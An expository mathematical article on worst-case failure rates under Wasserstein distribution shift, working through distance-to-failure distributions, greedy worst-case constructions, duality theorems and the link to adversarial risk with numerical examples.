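# Worst-case failure probability under Wasserstein distribution shift and the distance from inputs to failure

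## Failure regions, distances and transport budgets

A system's failure rate is the share of its inputs on which it goes wrong, so it depends on both the inputs and the system. An image classifier that mislabels 1 photograph in 1,000 from one camera may mislabel far more from another. Statisticians call such a change in the inputs distribution shift. Distributionally robust optimisation limits the size of the shift and computes the worst outcome within that limit. One common limit uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. Under that limit, the worst-case failure rate depends only on how far the original inputs lie from inputs on which the system fails.

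The worst failure rate a system can reach when its inputs shift depends on both its failure rate in testing and how far its working inputs lie from failing ones. Suppose two systems each fail on 0.1% of test inputs, and deployment can move inputs by 0.001 units on average. In the first system, every working input is at least 10 units from the nearest failing one. At most 0.001/10 = 0.01% of inputs can then move into failure, so the failure rate can rise to at most 0.11%. In the second system, 5% of inputs work but are only 0.01 units from the nearest failing one. Moving all of them into failure takes an average shift of 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 units, half of what is allowed, so the failure rate can reach at least 5.1%.

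### Where a system fails, and how far away that is

The nominal distribution P is the distribution of inputs on which the testers measured the system, before any shift. The failure region F is the set of inputs on which the system fails. For an image classifier, an input is a picture with its correct label, and F contains the pairs that the classifier gets wrong. In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) count a tie between the correct label's score and another label's as an error. For a classifier with continuous scores, this makes F a closed set, meaning that it contains its own boundary. Blanchet and Murthy (2016) assume that the set is closed when they compute worst-case probabilities in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*.

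The same vocabulary fits a controller that keeps a drone steady in gusty wind, once someone decides what counts as the input. *Continuous-Time Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control* (2026) places the uncertainty in the disturbance and considers all disturbance laws within a given Wasserstein distance of a nominal one. F is then the set of gusts that push the drone outside its safe limits. Pantazis and Chong (2026), in *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, instead treat the trajectory, made up of the states at every time step, as one random vector. A failure is then a trajectory that leaves its predicted set at any time step. A slight change in the wind can cause a large change in the path, so the same drone may be close to failure when distance is measured between disturbances and far from it when distance is measured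 between trajectories.

The distance to failure d(x) is the smallest distance from an input x to a point of F, and it is zero if x already fails. With c(x, x′) for the distance between two inputs,

d(x) = inf { c(x, x′) : x′ in F }.

Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, call this quantity the margin, or the distance to misclassification. From it comes the distance distribution G(r), the probability under P that an input lies within distance r of failure:

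G(r) = P( d(x) ≤ r ).

G(0) is the nominal failure rate, and G can only stay the same or increase as r grows. Both imaginary systems above have G(0) = 0.001. In the first, G stays at 0.001 for every r below 10, while in the second it reaches 0.051 by r = 0.01. According to Ho-Nguyen and Wright, the most popular training objective in work on adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a classifier) is to make G(r) small at one chosen r.

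For a neural network these distances are hard to compute exactly. For now, suppose that they are known.

### Moving probability from one distribution to another

Let Q be the distribution of inputs after the shift. A coupling of P and Q, also called a transport plan, is a joint distribution of pairs (x, x′) in which x follows P and x′ follows Q. It lays down how much probability moves from each place to each other place. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give the usual picture: P and Q are two piles of dirt, and the coupling is a plan for shovelling the first into the shape of the second. Many plans do the job, and most of them waste effort. The Wasserstein distance of order p takes the cheapest:

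W_p(P, Q) = ( the least average of c(x, x′)^p over all couplings )^(1/p), for 1 ≤ p < ∞.

For order infinity the average gives way to a maximum. W_∞(P, Q) is the least possible largest move, ignoring moves of probability zero.

Two points are enough to work an example by hand. Let A and B be inputs 2 units apart. P puts probability 0.9 on A and 0.1 on B, while Q puts 0.7 on A and 0.3 on B. Any coupling must carry a net 0.2 from A to B. It may also carry some amount n from B to A, but then it has to send the same n back, and the total on the road becomes 0.2 + 2n. Drawing x and x′ independently, for instance, is a valid coupling that moves 0.27 one way and 0.07 the other, at an average distance of 0.34 × 2 = 0.68. The cheapest plan sets n to zero. It moves 0.2 of the probability by 2 units and leaves the rest where it is, so

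- W_1 = 0.2 × 2 = 0.4,
- W_2 = √(0.2 × 2²) ≈ 0.89,
- W_∞ = 2.

If A works and B fails, this shift triples the failure rate, from 10% to 30%. The size of the shift depends on the order of the Wasserstein distance, because a higher order gives more weight to long moves, so each order represents a different kind of adversary.

The transport budget ε is the largest Wasserstein distance allowed between P and the shifted distribution. All distributions within this budget form the Wasserstein ball of radius ε around P. The budget has the same units as the input metric, so at order 1, ε limits the average distance moved. Published radii don't always use these units. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) omits the root from the Wasserstein distance and typically uses a squared distance as the cost, so its radius corresponds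 to ε² at order 2.

### What a Kullback–Leibler ball leaves out

There are other ways to say that Q stays near P. According to Blanchet and Murthy, the most popular has been the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under Q of the logarithm of the ratio of Q's probability to P's. For the two-point example it is about 0.15, and it would be the same if A and B were 2,000 units apart, because the formula doesn't include distance.

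The KL divergence of Q from P is infinite when Q gives positive probability to an input that P never produces, because the ratio of their probabilities has a zero in its denominator. Suppose P puts all its probability on input A, and Q moves one thousandth of that probability to a new input 0.01 units away. The order-1 Wasserstein distance between them is only 0.00001, but the KL divergence is infinite, so no KL ball of finite radius around P contains Q. This is a problem for failure rates because if P gives the failure region probability zero, so does every distribution in any finite KL ball around P. A tester who used a finite test set as P and saw no failures would compute a worst-case failure rate of exactly zero.

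When a KL ball is centred on a finite test set, the adversary can only reweight inputs already in that set. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) concludes that such a ball never contains the true distribution if that distribution has a density. *On Over-Conservatism Under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (2026) limits a weighted sum of a Wasserstein term and a KL term, and proves that any positive weight on the KL term still confines the adversary to the observed points. This keeps the optimisation problem finite-dimensional but excludes every unseen input.

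The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) shows that some φ-divergences, the family that includes KL, can stay finite when Q puts probability on new inputs. Total variation and the KL divergence with its arguments reversed are two examples. Researchers often bar Q from new inputs when using these divergences, but that is a separate restriction. Some papers, such as *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020), therefore go too far in extending the complaint about KL to the whole family. Total variation still doesn't account for how far probability moves, though. A total-variation ball of radius 0.01 lets one hundredth of the probability move into F from anywhere, so if F is nonempty, the worst-case rate is G(0) + 0.01 however close the system is to failure.

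Wasserstein distance measures a shift by how far it moves probability mass, so a Wasserstein ball suits shifts that change inputs slightly, such as a new lens, a worn sensor or slightly stronger wind. It is poorly suited to shifts that change how often each kind of input occurs. For example, deployment might bring the same kinds of photograph as the test but twice as many taken at night. Night scenes are far from day scenes in pixel distance, so this reweighting may use up a large transport budget even though its KL divergence is modest.

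### Labels and the choice of metric

In classification, each input has a label, so the metric must also define the distance between examples with different labels. If that distance were small, an adversary could cause a failure by changing the label of a cat picture to "dog" without changing the picture. Sinha et al. and Le et al. prevent this with a transport cost that equals the ordinary distance between pictures when the labels agree and is infinite when they differ. This is called label-preserving transport. The distance from a cat picture to failure is then the distance to the nearest picture that the classifier does not label "cat".

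Label-preserving transport cannot change the share of each label. If half the test images were cats and 60% of the deployment images are, the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is infinite and the shift lies outside every ball, so a change in the mix of classes needs separate treatment. Label-preserving transport also keeps an image's original label however far the image moves. If the adversary turns a cat into something that any person would call a dog, the answer "dog" still counts as a failure. Counting failures this way makes sense only for moves too short to change the true label.

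Sinha and colleagues point out that infinite transport costs can also confine all changes to a small region of an image. Finite weights discourage changes without forbidding them. *Stable Adversarial Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2020) learns a separate weight for each input variable from data gathered in several environments, which gives some variables a higher transport cost than others and alters the shape of the ball.

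Every quantity defined so far depends on the chosen metric. Adding 0.01 to each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image (32 by 32 pixels, three colours) moves the image by 0.01 if the metric is the largest single change, and by about 0.55 if it is Euclidean distance. A budget, a distance to failure or a worst-case rate therefore means little unless the metric is stated. No theorem about Wasserstein balls determines which metric matches the shifts that a deployed system will meet.

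The literature on adversarial images also uses the Wasserstein distance to compare two individual images. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) treats an image as a pile of brightness spread over its pixels and measures a change by how far the brightness moves. Sliding a picture one pixel to the right is a small change on this measure, even though many pixel values change completely, while greying every pixel slightly can be a large one, because brightness has to cross the picture. With a radius of 0.1, equivalent to moving 10% of an image's brightness by one pixel, their attack cut the accuracy of a standard classifier on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, from 94.7% to 3%. *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (2020) later repaired a flaw in their definition so that it covers all images of the same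 dimensions. The distance in a transport budget instead compares two distributions over pictures, and the mass it moves is probability, a contrast that Wong and colleagues draw with the approach of Sinha's group. The brightness-moving distance could serve as the metric c in a transport budget, but a radius from Wong and colleagues' experiments is not itself a transport budget.

### Ten inputs and a budget

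As an example, suppose P consists of ten inputs, each with probability 0.1. The table gives their distances from failure.

| Distance to failure r | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G(r) | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |

One input already fails, so the nominal failure rate is 10%. The transport budget is ε = 0.06. The table does not show what the inputs are, how many dimensions they have or what shape the failure region has.

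The worst-case failure rate is the supremum, or least upper bound, of the probability of F over all distributions within budget:

V_p(ε) = sup { Q(F) : W_p(P, Q) ≤ ε }.

Ho-Nguyen and Wright study this quantity at order 1 for classifiers with finitely many data points, as in the example with ten inputs. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation*, Ahn, Chen and Zheng (2026) study it at order 2 for a normal distribution and a convex region that is far from the distribution's centre and has a tiny nominal probability.

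At order 1, the adversary may move the ten inputs by up to 0.06 units on average, and it may move part of an input's probability and leave the rest. Moving half the probability of the input at distance 1 into F uses 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 of this budget and raises the failure rate to 15%. Moving a tenth of the probability of the input at distance 5 uses the same amount but raises the failure rate only to 11%. Both shifted distributions lie inside the ball, but the adversary can reach a failure rate above 15%.

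## How the worst-case distribution is built and what failure rate it reaches

At order 1, each move uses up the budget in proportion to its length and raises the failure rate only if it ends in the failure region. The adversary therefore moves the working inputs nearest to the failure region first and continues outwards until the budget runs out.

### Nearest inputs first

No other distribution within the budget has a higher failure rate. To show this, let Q be any distribution within the budget, and let (X, X′) be a coupling of P and Q in which the average distance between X and X′ is at most ε. Let v(x) be the share of the probability at x that the coupling sends into F, so the failure rate under Q is E[v(X)]. Probability sent from x into F moves at least d(x), because no failing point is closer. The average distance is therefore at least E[d(X)v(X)], which gives E[d(X)v(X)] ≤ ε.

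The reverse also holds. Given any shares v(x) between 0 and 1 with E[d(X)v(X)] ≤ ε, the adversary can send that share of each input to its closest failing point and leave the rest where it is. The resulting distribution lies within the budget and has failure rate E[v(X)]. The search over every distribution in the ball thus shrinks to a search over shares:

maximise E[v(X)] subject to E[d(X)v(X)] ≤ ε and 0 ≤ v(x) ≤ 1.

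For finitely many inputs, this is the fractional knapsack problem, where the goal is to fill a bag of limited capacity with divisible goods of the greatest total value. The capacity is ε. An input with probability p and distance d has value p and weight pd, so its value per unit of weight is 1/d, and the adversary should move the inputs in order of increasing distance. Any other allocation can be improved. Suppose the adversary moves some probability at distance 0.8 but leaves some at distance 0.3 unmoved. Swapping equal amounts of the two keeps the failure rate the same and frees 0.5 units of budget per unit of probability swapped, which the adversary can use to cause more failures.

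In the ten-input example, with its budget of 0.06, the greedy allocation runs as follows.

- The input at distance 0 already fails and costs nothing, so the rate starts at 0.10.
- Moving the input at 0.2 costs 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 and brings the rate to 0.20.
- Moving the input at 0.3 costs 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 and brings the rate to 0.30.
- The remaining 0.01 buys 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 of the probability at distance 0.5.

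The worst-case failure rate is 0.32, more than three times the nominal 0.10. The adversary does not move the six farthest inputs, so doubling their distances to failure would not change the result.

*Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2018) gives the same recipe as a formula for N equally likely inputs, sorted from nearest to farthest from failure. Let j be the largest number for which the first j distances add up to at most εN. The adversary moves all the probability of those j inputs to failure, then a fraction q of the next input's probability, where q is what remains of εN divided by that input's distance. The worst-case rate is (j + q)/N. In the example, εN is 0.6, the first three distances add up to 0.5 and the fourth is 0.5, so q = 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and the rate is 3.2/10.

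The worst-case distribution in this example puts probability on 11 points. Nine of the ten inputs either stay in place or move whole, and the tenth is split between two points. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, prove that N + 1 points are enough for N inputs in general. Their result also covers payoffs other than failure, provided that a worst-case distribution exists.

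The construction also works when an input is a large object, as long as its distance to failure can be computed. Bomze, De Vicente and Küçükyavuz (2026) apply it to an uncertain matrix in *Distributionally robust chance-constrained standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity*. An example is the matrix of variances and covariances for the shares in a portfolio. Suppose the portfolio fails when its variance reaches a limit t, and let the distance between two matrices be the largest change in any entry. The portfolio's weights are nonnegative and add up to 1, so changing every entry by at most r changes the variance by at most r. The distance to failure is then t minus the current variance.

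Chen and colleagues illustrate the worst case with a triangle of safe points, where the adversary moves each point it selects to the nearest edge. Moving a point deeper into F would use more of the budget without adding failures, so worst-case failures are always borderline. For a classifier, they are inputs on which the correct label ties with another.

Repeating the allocation for larger budgets gives the whole curve. The table lists the budgets at which the adversary finishes moving another input.

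| Budget ε | 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 1.43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case rate V_1(ε) | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |

Between neighbouring columns, the failure rate rises linearly with the budget. The slope is 1/d, where d is the distance to failure of the input being moved, and it falls from 5 to 0.2. A budget of 0.18 raises the failure rate to one half, and is one eighth of the budget needed to make every input fail.

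### A price on distance

The greedy argument finds a bad distribution. A guarantee needs the opposite, a proof that no distribution in the ball is worse. Blanchet and Murthy supply one through a second formula for the same quantity, called the dual:

V_1(ε) = inf over λ ≥ 0 of { λε + E[ max(0, 1 − λd(X)) ] }.

One can read λ as a penalty per unit of distance. Suppose the adversary has no fixed budget but loses λ for each unit of probability it moves one unit of distance, and gains 1 for each unit of probability that ends in F. Moving probability from x to F then yields a net gain of 1 − λd(x) per unit, so it is worthwhile only if x is closer to failure than 1/λ. The expectation in the formula is the adversary's total net gain, and λε is the penalty for using the whole budget. The net gain is 1 for inputs that already fail, falls linearly with distance and is zero beyond 1/λ. A separate proof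 of the bound starts from the steepness of this ramp function.

One half of the formula, that V_1(ε) is never larger than the expression in braces, takes only a few lines. For any two inputs x and x′ and any λ ≥ 0, write 1_F(x′) for the number that is 1 if x′ fails and 0 if it works. Then

1_F(x′) ≤ λc(x, x′) + max(0, 1 − λd(x)).

If x′ works, the left side is 0 and the right side is not negative. If x′ fails, then c(x, x′) is at least d(x), so the right side is at least λd(x) + 1 − λd(x) = 1. Now take the average over a coupling of P and Q. The left side becomes Q(F). On the right, the average of c(X, X′) is at most ε for every Q in the ball, so

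Q(F) ≤ λε + E[ max(0, 1 − λd(X)) ].

This holds for every Q within the budget and every λ, and optimisation theorists call it weak duality. Nobody has to find the best λ to use it, because each λ already proves a bound. For the ten inputs, different prices give these bounds:

| λ | 0 | 1 | 1.25 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on V_1(0.06) | 1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.325 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

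At λ = 2 the first term is 2 × 0.06 = 0.12. Only the inputs at distances 0, 0.2 and 0.3 are closer than 1/2, and they contribute 0.1 × (1 + 0.6 + 0.4) = 0.20. The total is 0.32, which matches the rate that the greedy allocation reached, so 32% is the highest failure rate of any distribution in the ball. In this example, any λ from 1.25 to 3 gives a bound within three percentage points of the true value.

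### What strong duality adds

With weak duality alone, the upper bound found by minimising over λ is valid but might be far above the worst-case failure probability. Strong duality means the two are equal.

For failure rates, one can check this by hand whenever each input has a closest failing point. Let r* be the threshold radius, the distance up to which the greedy adversary moves inputs, and set λ = 1/r*. Only two steps in the proof of weak duality can be strict inequalities, and both are equalities for the greedy plan. In the first, both sides equal 1 for an input that the adversary moves, because it travels exactly d(x), and both sides equal 0 for an input that stays, because it lies at distance r* or more. The second is an equality because the greedy plan uses the whole budget. The failure rate it reaches therefore equals the upper bound at λ = 1/r*.

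Blanchet and Murthy's general theorem also covers payoffs other than failure, and settings where no worst-case distribution exists and the adversary can only come arbitrarily close to the supremum. It replaces a search over infinitely many distributions with a search over the single number λ. The only distribution left in the formula is P, which a tester can sample.

Gao and Kleywegt independently published a very similar theorem a few days after Blanchet and Murthy's first version. Gao and Kleywegt's proof is constructive, like the check above. It uses the conditions for the best λ to build distributions whose payoff approaches the dual value. They present their result as valid for infinite-dimensional problems, but Blanchet and Murthy object that the proof, as far as they understand it, implicitly assumes that closed balls are compact. That assumption fails in spaces of functions. The objection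 matters if an input is an entire gust of wind in continuous time, but not if it is an image with a fixed number of pixels.

Blanchet and Murthy assume that every transport cost is finite, but label-preserving transport assigns an infinite cost to changing a label. *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk in Marginal Problems via Optimal Transport* (Fan, Park and Xu, 2023) restates a later theorem by Zhang and colleagues that allows infinite costs for any positive budget. By the theorem's convention, an infinite cost stays infinite even when multiplied by λ = 0, so the adversary still cannot change labels.

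### The threshold radius and the enlarged failure region

The worst-case rate takes its simplest form when P spreads its probability smoothly over distances. Define the cumulative cost

h(r) = E[ d(X); d(X) ≤ r ],

where the notation means that inputs farther than r count as zero in the average. This is the budget that the adversary needs to move every input within distance r of failure. It grows with r, and the adversary stops where it reaches the budget. Blanchet and Murthy's Theorem 3 states that if h has no jump at r* = 1/λ*, where λ* is the best price in the dual, then

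V_1(ε) = G(r*), with r* determined by h(r*) = ε.

The condition is on the cumulative cost h, not the transport cost c. It holds when there is zero probability at exactly the distance r*.

By the theorem, the worst-case failure rate over all the distributions considered equals the probability, under the nominal distribution P alone, that an input lies in the failure region or within a distance r* of it. If inputs are numbers on a line and the system fails at or above a, the worst-case failure rate is P's probability of a value of at least a − r*. Blanchet and Murthy developed the result to calculate an insurer's probability of ruin, where enlarging the failure region means slightly lowering the threshold for ruin.

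A smooth example makes the sizes concrete. Suppose that distances to failure are spread evenly between 0 and 2, so that G(r) = r/2 and the nominal failure rate is zero. Inputs within r of failure have an average distance of r/2 and total probability r/2, so h(r) = r²/4. Setting this equal to ε gives r* = 2√ε, and hence

V_1(ε) = √ε for budgets up to 1.

A budget of 0.01 produces a failure rate of 10%, and a budget of 0.04 produces 20%. The adversary can cause failures even when there are none under P, because some inputs lie arbitrarily close to failure and moving them there uses almost none of the budget.

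The margin in this example is 0.2 units wide, twenty times the budget of 0.01. A few inputs can move much farther than ε while the average move stays at ε, because the rest stay still. Testers who use a budget of ε to justify counting only the inputs within ε of failure therefore understate the risk. For the ten inputs, they would get G(0.06) = 0.10, but the true worst case is 0.32. Ho-Nguyen and Wright cite a proof by Pydi and Jog that G(ε) never exceeds the order-1 worst case, because making every input within ε of failure fail requires an average move of at most ε. G(ε) would equal the worst case if the budget capped each move instead of the average, as it does at order infinity.

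When h has no convenient formula, Blanchet and Murthy suggest estimating it from samples of P. A tester computes the distance to failure for each sample, sorts the distances, and adds them up until the running total divided by the number of samples reaches ε. The last distance added is the estimate of r*.

### When the threshold falls on an input

For the ten inputs, h does jump, from 0.05 just below r = 0.5 to 0.10 at r = 0.5. The budget of 0.06 lies between these values, so the threshold radius is still 0.5, but the simple formula fails. It gives a failure rate of G(0.5) = 0.4, which the adversary cannot reach within the budget. Moving only the inputs strictly closer than 0.5 gives a failure rate of 0.3 and leaves part of the budget unused.

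Blanchet and Murthy resolve this with a biased coin. Whenever the adversary meets an input at exactly the threshold, it moves the input with probability

(ε − h₋)/(h₊ − h₋),

where h₋ is the cost of moving everything strictly closer than r* and h₊ also includes the inputs at r*. In the example this is (0.06 − 0.05)/(0.10 − 0.05) = 0.2. The adversary moves the input at distance 0.5 one time in five, which adds 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 to the rate. In general the worst-case rate is

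V_1(ε) = P( d(X) < r* ) + (ε − h₋)/r*.

An input with probability 0.1 represents a kind of case that occurs in a tenth of all uses, and a distribution shift may well alter only some of those occurrences. The Wasserstein ball contains such partial shifts, so the worst-case calculation must allow them. If the adversary had to move all of an input's probability together, it could reach a failure rate of only 30% with the same budget.

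The worst-case distribution need not be unique. If three inputs lie exactly at the threshold, the adversary can split the probability mass of any one of them, or move a little from all three. If an input has several closest failing points, the adversary can move it to any of them. All these choices give the same failure rate, so a computed worst-case distribution may be one of many and should not be used to predict which inputs will fail.

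### Why the failure region is closed

The definition of F includes its boundary because otherwise an input could be at distance zero from failure without failing. For example, suppose inputs are numbers, the system fails only above 0, and P puts all its probability on 0. The nominal failure rate is zero, but the distance to failure is also zero, so G(0) = 1. Counting the boundary as failing makes G(0) equal to the nominal rate.

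Closedness of the failure set also lets the adversary attain the worst-case failure rate. Suppose every input is at 0, the system fails only strictly above 1, and the adversary can move inputs by an average distance of at most 1. Moving all inputs to 1 produces no failures, but moving slightly less than all of the probability to slightly above 1 produces a failure rate arbitrarily close to 100%. The supremum is 1 whether or not the failure set includes its boundary, but no distribution attains it when the boundary is excluded.

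For positive budgets, assuming that F is closed is mostly a matter of convenience. Blanchet and Murthy's theorem requires the payoff to be upper semicontinuous, meaning that it doesn't drop suddenly in the limit, and the indicator of a closed set satisfies this. The theorem that Fan and colleagues restate requires only that F be measurable, as every set likely to arise in practice is. At budget zero, however, whether F includes its boundary can matter as much as it does in the first example.

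*Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* makes a matching choice for safe regions bounded by flat faces. It excludes the faces from the safe set when computing the worst-case probability of being unsafe, so a point moved exactly onto a face counts as unsafe. It includes them when computing the best-case probability of being safe, so the same point then counts as safe.

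### Small budgets on a finite sample

On a finite sample, the start of the curve depends on a single distance. Let η be the smallest positive distance to failure among the sampled inputs. With a small enough budget the adversary cannot finish moving even one input, so it spends everything on the closest. Proposition 2.2 of Ho-Nguyen and Wright gives the result:

V_1(ε) = G(0) + ε/η.

Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove this formula for budgets no larger than the smallest value of probability times distance among the working inputs. For the ten inputs, that limit is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and up to it the worst-case rate is 0.1 + 5ε. At a budget of 0.06, the formula would give 0.40 rather than the true 0.32, because the adversary has already moved all the probability at distance 0.2, and moving the rest uses more of the budget per unit of probability. Above the limit, they give only a lower bound, G(0)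 plus the probability of the least likely working input.

The condition is stricter than necessary when inputs have unequal probabilities. A rare input far from failure can have the smallest product of probability and distance, even though the adversary would not move its probability. The formula remains exact until the adversary has moved all the probability at distance η.

Ho-Nguyen and Wright use the proposition to explain what robust training does. Suppose two classifiers make the same number of errors on the training sample, and their smallest positive distances are 0.2 and 0.4. The worst-case error rate then rises by 5ε for the first and 2.5ε for the second. Minimising the worst-case rate therefore selects, among the classifiers with the fewest errors, the one whose closest correct input lies farthest from failure. This extends the maximum-margin principle of support vector machines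 to data that no classifier can separate perfectly. The more common approach of minimising G(r) at one fixed r does not favour the larger distance once every correct input is more than r from failure.

The proposition is of limited use for measuring risk, because the range of budgets it covers shrinks as the sample grows. With 10,000 equally likely test images and the closest correctly classified one at distance 0.2 from failure, the formula holds up to a budget of 0.2/10,000 = 0.00002. Over that range the failure rate rises by only one image in 10,000. The slope also depends on a single image, and a new sample might contain a closer one. A continuous distribution usually has no smallest positive distance, which is why Ho-Nguyen and Wright restrict this part of their analysis to finitely many inputs. In the smooth example above, the rate √ε has infinite slope at zero.

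### Only the distances matter

Nothing in the dual refers to the system except through d(X), so the worst-case rate depends only on the distance distribution G. Writing λ as 1/r makes this explicit, because the expected profit at that price is the average height of G between 0 and r:

V_1(ε) = inf over r > 0 of { ( ε + ∫₀^r G(s) ds ) / r }.

For the ten inputs, the area under G up to r = 0.5 is 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.06 = 0.10, and (0.06 + 0.10)/0.5 is again 0.32. An image classifier and a drone controller with the same G have the same worst-case rate at every budget, even if their inputs have different numbers of dimensions. Whether F is one large block or thousands of scattered specks matters only if it changes the distances from inputs to F. Lowering G anywhere either lowers the worst-case rate or leaves it unchanged.

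Each multiplier λ gives a bound that is a straight line in the budget ε, and V_1 is the lowest of these lines at each ε. V_1 is therefore concave, as Ho-Nguyen and Wright note, so it never gets steeper as the budget grows. Its slope is the best multiplier, λ* = 1/r*, wherever that multiplier is unique. At ε = 0.06 the slope for the ten inputs is 2, so increasing the budget by 0.001 raises the worst-case failure rate by 0.002.

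The worst-case failure rate V_1(ε) reaches 1 once the budget ε is at least E[d(X)], the mean distance to failure, because that budget is enough to move every input to its closest failing point. In the dual, the optimal multiplier is then zero. For the ten inputs the mean distance is 1.43, the last budget in the table. With label-preserving transport the mean distance can be infinite. For example, a classifier that answers "cat" to every picture never fails on a cat, however much the picture changes, so its cats are infinitely far from failure. If half of the pictures show cats, its failure rate is 50% at every budget, since all the other pictures fail already.

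When the mean distance is finite, concavity also keeps the worst-case failure rate on or above the straight line from G(0) at budget zero to 1 at a budget equal to the mean distance. A budget of a tenth of the mean distance therefore always lets the adversary turn at least a tenth of the working probability into failures. The rate lies exactly on this line when all working inputs are equally far from failure. If the nine working inputs of the example were all about 1.59 from failure, the mean distance would still be 1.43, but a budget of 0.06 would raise the failure rate to about 14% instead of 32%.

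## Which adversary each order of Wasserstein distance represents

At order 1, the transport budget limits only the average distance moved, so the adversary can leave most inputs alone and move a few of them far. At higher orders, long moves use up more of the budget. Suppose an adversary moves 1% of the probability, all of it equally far. A budget of ε then allows a distance of 100ε at order 1, 10ε at order 2 and ε at order infinity. For a share m of the probability and a finite order p, the distance is ε/m^(1/p).

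### One formula for every finite order

A distribution lies within order-p distance ε of P when some coupling of the two gives c^p an average of at most ε^p, where c is the distance between inputs. Fan and colleagues note that a minimum-cost coupling exists whenever the cost is lower semicontinuous, meaning it never jumps upwards in the limit. The order-p problem is therefore the order-1 problem with c^p as the cost and ε^p as the budget. Squared distance violates the triangle inequality, because one move of 2 units has a cost of 4 while two moves of 1 unit have a total cost of 2. The duality argument still holds because it does not use that inequality. Ho-Nguyen and Wright state the dual for any nonnegative, lower semicontinuous cost that is zero only between identical inputs.

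Under the new cost, the cheapest way from x to failure costs d(x)^p. Writing the price λ as 1/r^p turns the dual into

V_p(ε) = inf over r > 0 of { (ε/r)^p + E[ max(0, 1 − (d(X)/r)^p) ] }.

If no probability lies exactly at the threshold radius r*, then V_p(ε) = G(r*), where r* solves

E[ d(X)^p; d(X) ≤ r* ] = ε^p.

If some does, the adversary moves part of it, as at order 1.

Raising distances to a power doesn't change which inputs are closest to failure, so the adversary still moves the nearest inputs first, and only its stopping point changes. For the ten inputs at order 2, the budget of 0.06 becomes 0.06² = 0.0036. Moving all the probability of the input at distance 0.2 would use 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.004, so the adversary can move only nine tenths of it. The worst-case rate is 0.10 + 0.09 = 0.19, and the threshold radius is 0.2, compared with 0.5 at order 1. The formula gives the same rate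 at r = 0.2, where its terms are 0.09 and 0.10.

### Order infinity and adversarial risk

At order infinity, no input may move farther than ε. Saving effort on one input therefore gains the adversary nothing on another, and it can make an input fail exactly when there is a failing input within ε. The worst-case rate is

V_∞(ε) = G(ε).

Researchers who study adversarial examples call this share of inputs the adversarial risk. For the ten inputs it is G(0.06) = 0.10.

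If Q is within order-infinity distance ε of P, some coupling (X, X′) moves no input farther than ε. Whenever X′ fails, X is within ε of a failing input, so Q(F), the probability that X′ fails, is at most G(ε). This bound is attained by moving every input within ε of failure to its nearest failing input and leaving the rest in place. No move exceeds ε, and the new distribution has failure rate G(ε).

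The first half needs a coupling with no move beyond ε, but W_∞ is defined as an infimum over couplings, so the definition guarantees only couplings whose largest moves are below ε + δ, for any δ > 0. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, take a sequence of couplings with largest moves below ε + 1/n. Both marginals are fixed, so probability can't escape to infinity along the sequence, and Prokhorov's theorem gives a subsequence that converges to a coupling with no move beyond ε.

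Khim and Loh (2019), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, prove the same equality for losses that are continuous or take finitely many values, which includes a failure indicator because it takes only two. The equality also connects the Wasserstein framework to adversarial training, which fits a network to the worst version of each training input within ε. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) describes adversarial training as a special case of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimisation and credits the observation to Staib and Jegelka.

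Order infinity is the only order at which a positive budget can leave the failure rate unchanged, because at any finite order the adversary can move some probability into F, provided that some working input is a finite distance away. Even at order infinity, the worst-case rate in a two-class problem can be zero only if the classes are at least 2ε apart, as Pydi and Jog point out in their later paper. If a cat picture and a dog picture are closer than that, the picture halfway between them is within ε of both, and whichever answer the classifier gives for it is wrong for one of them.

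### Measurability, boundaries and attainment

The short proof assumes that G(ε) is a well-defined probability and that the adversary can choose a failing target for every input at once. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, work out when both assumptions hold. They write that neglecting such details has led to incorrect proofs in the theoretical literature.

Ordinary probability theory assigns probabilities to Borel sets, the sets built from open sets in countably many steps. F may be Borel while the set of inputs within ε of it is not. Pydi and Jog's example starts from a Borel set in the plane whose projection onto one axis is not Borel. They bend the plane into a half-cylinder of radius ε, so that the points on the cylinder's central axis within ε of the bent set form exactly that projection. The enlarged set is still analytic, and every probability distribution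 extends uniquely to analytic sets, so the adversarial risk is still defined. If F is closed, the distance to failure is continuous, so the inputs with d(x) ≤ ε form a closed set, which is Borel.

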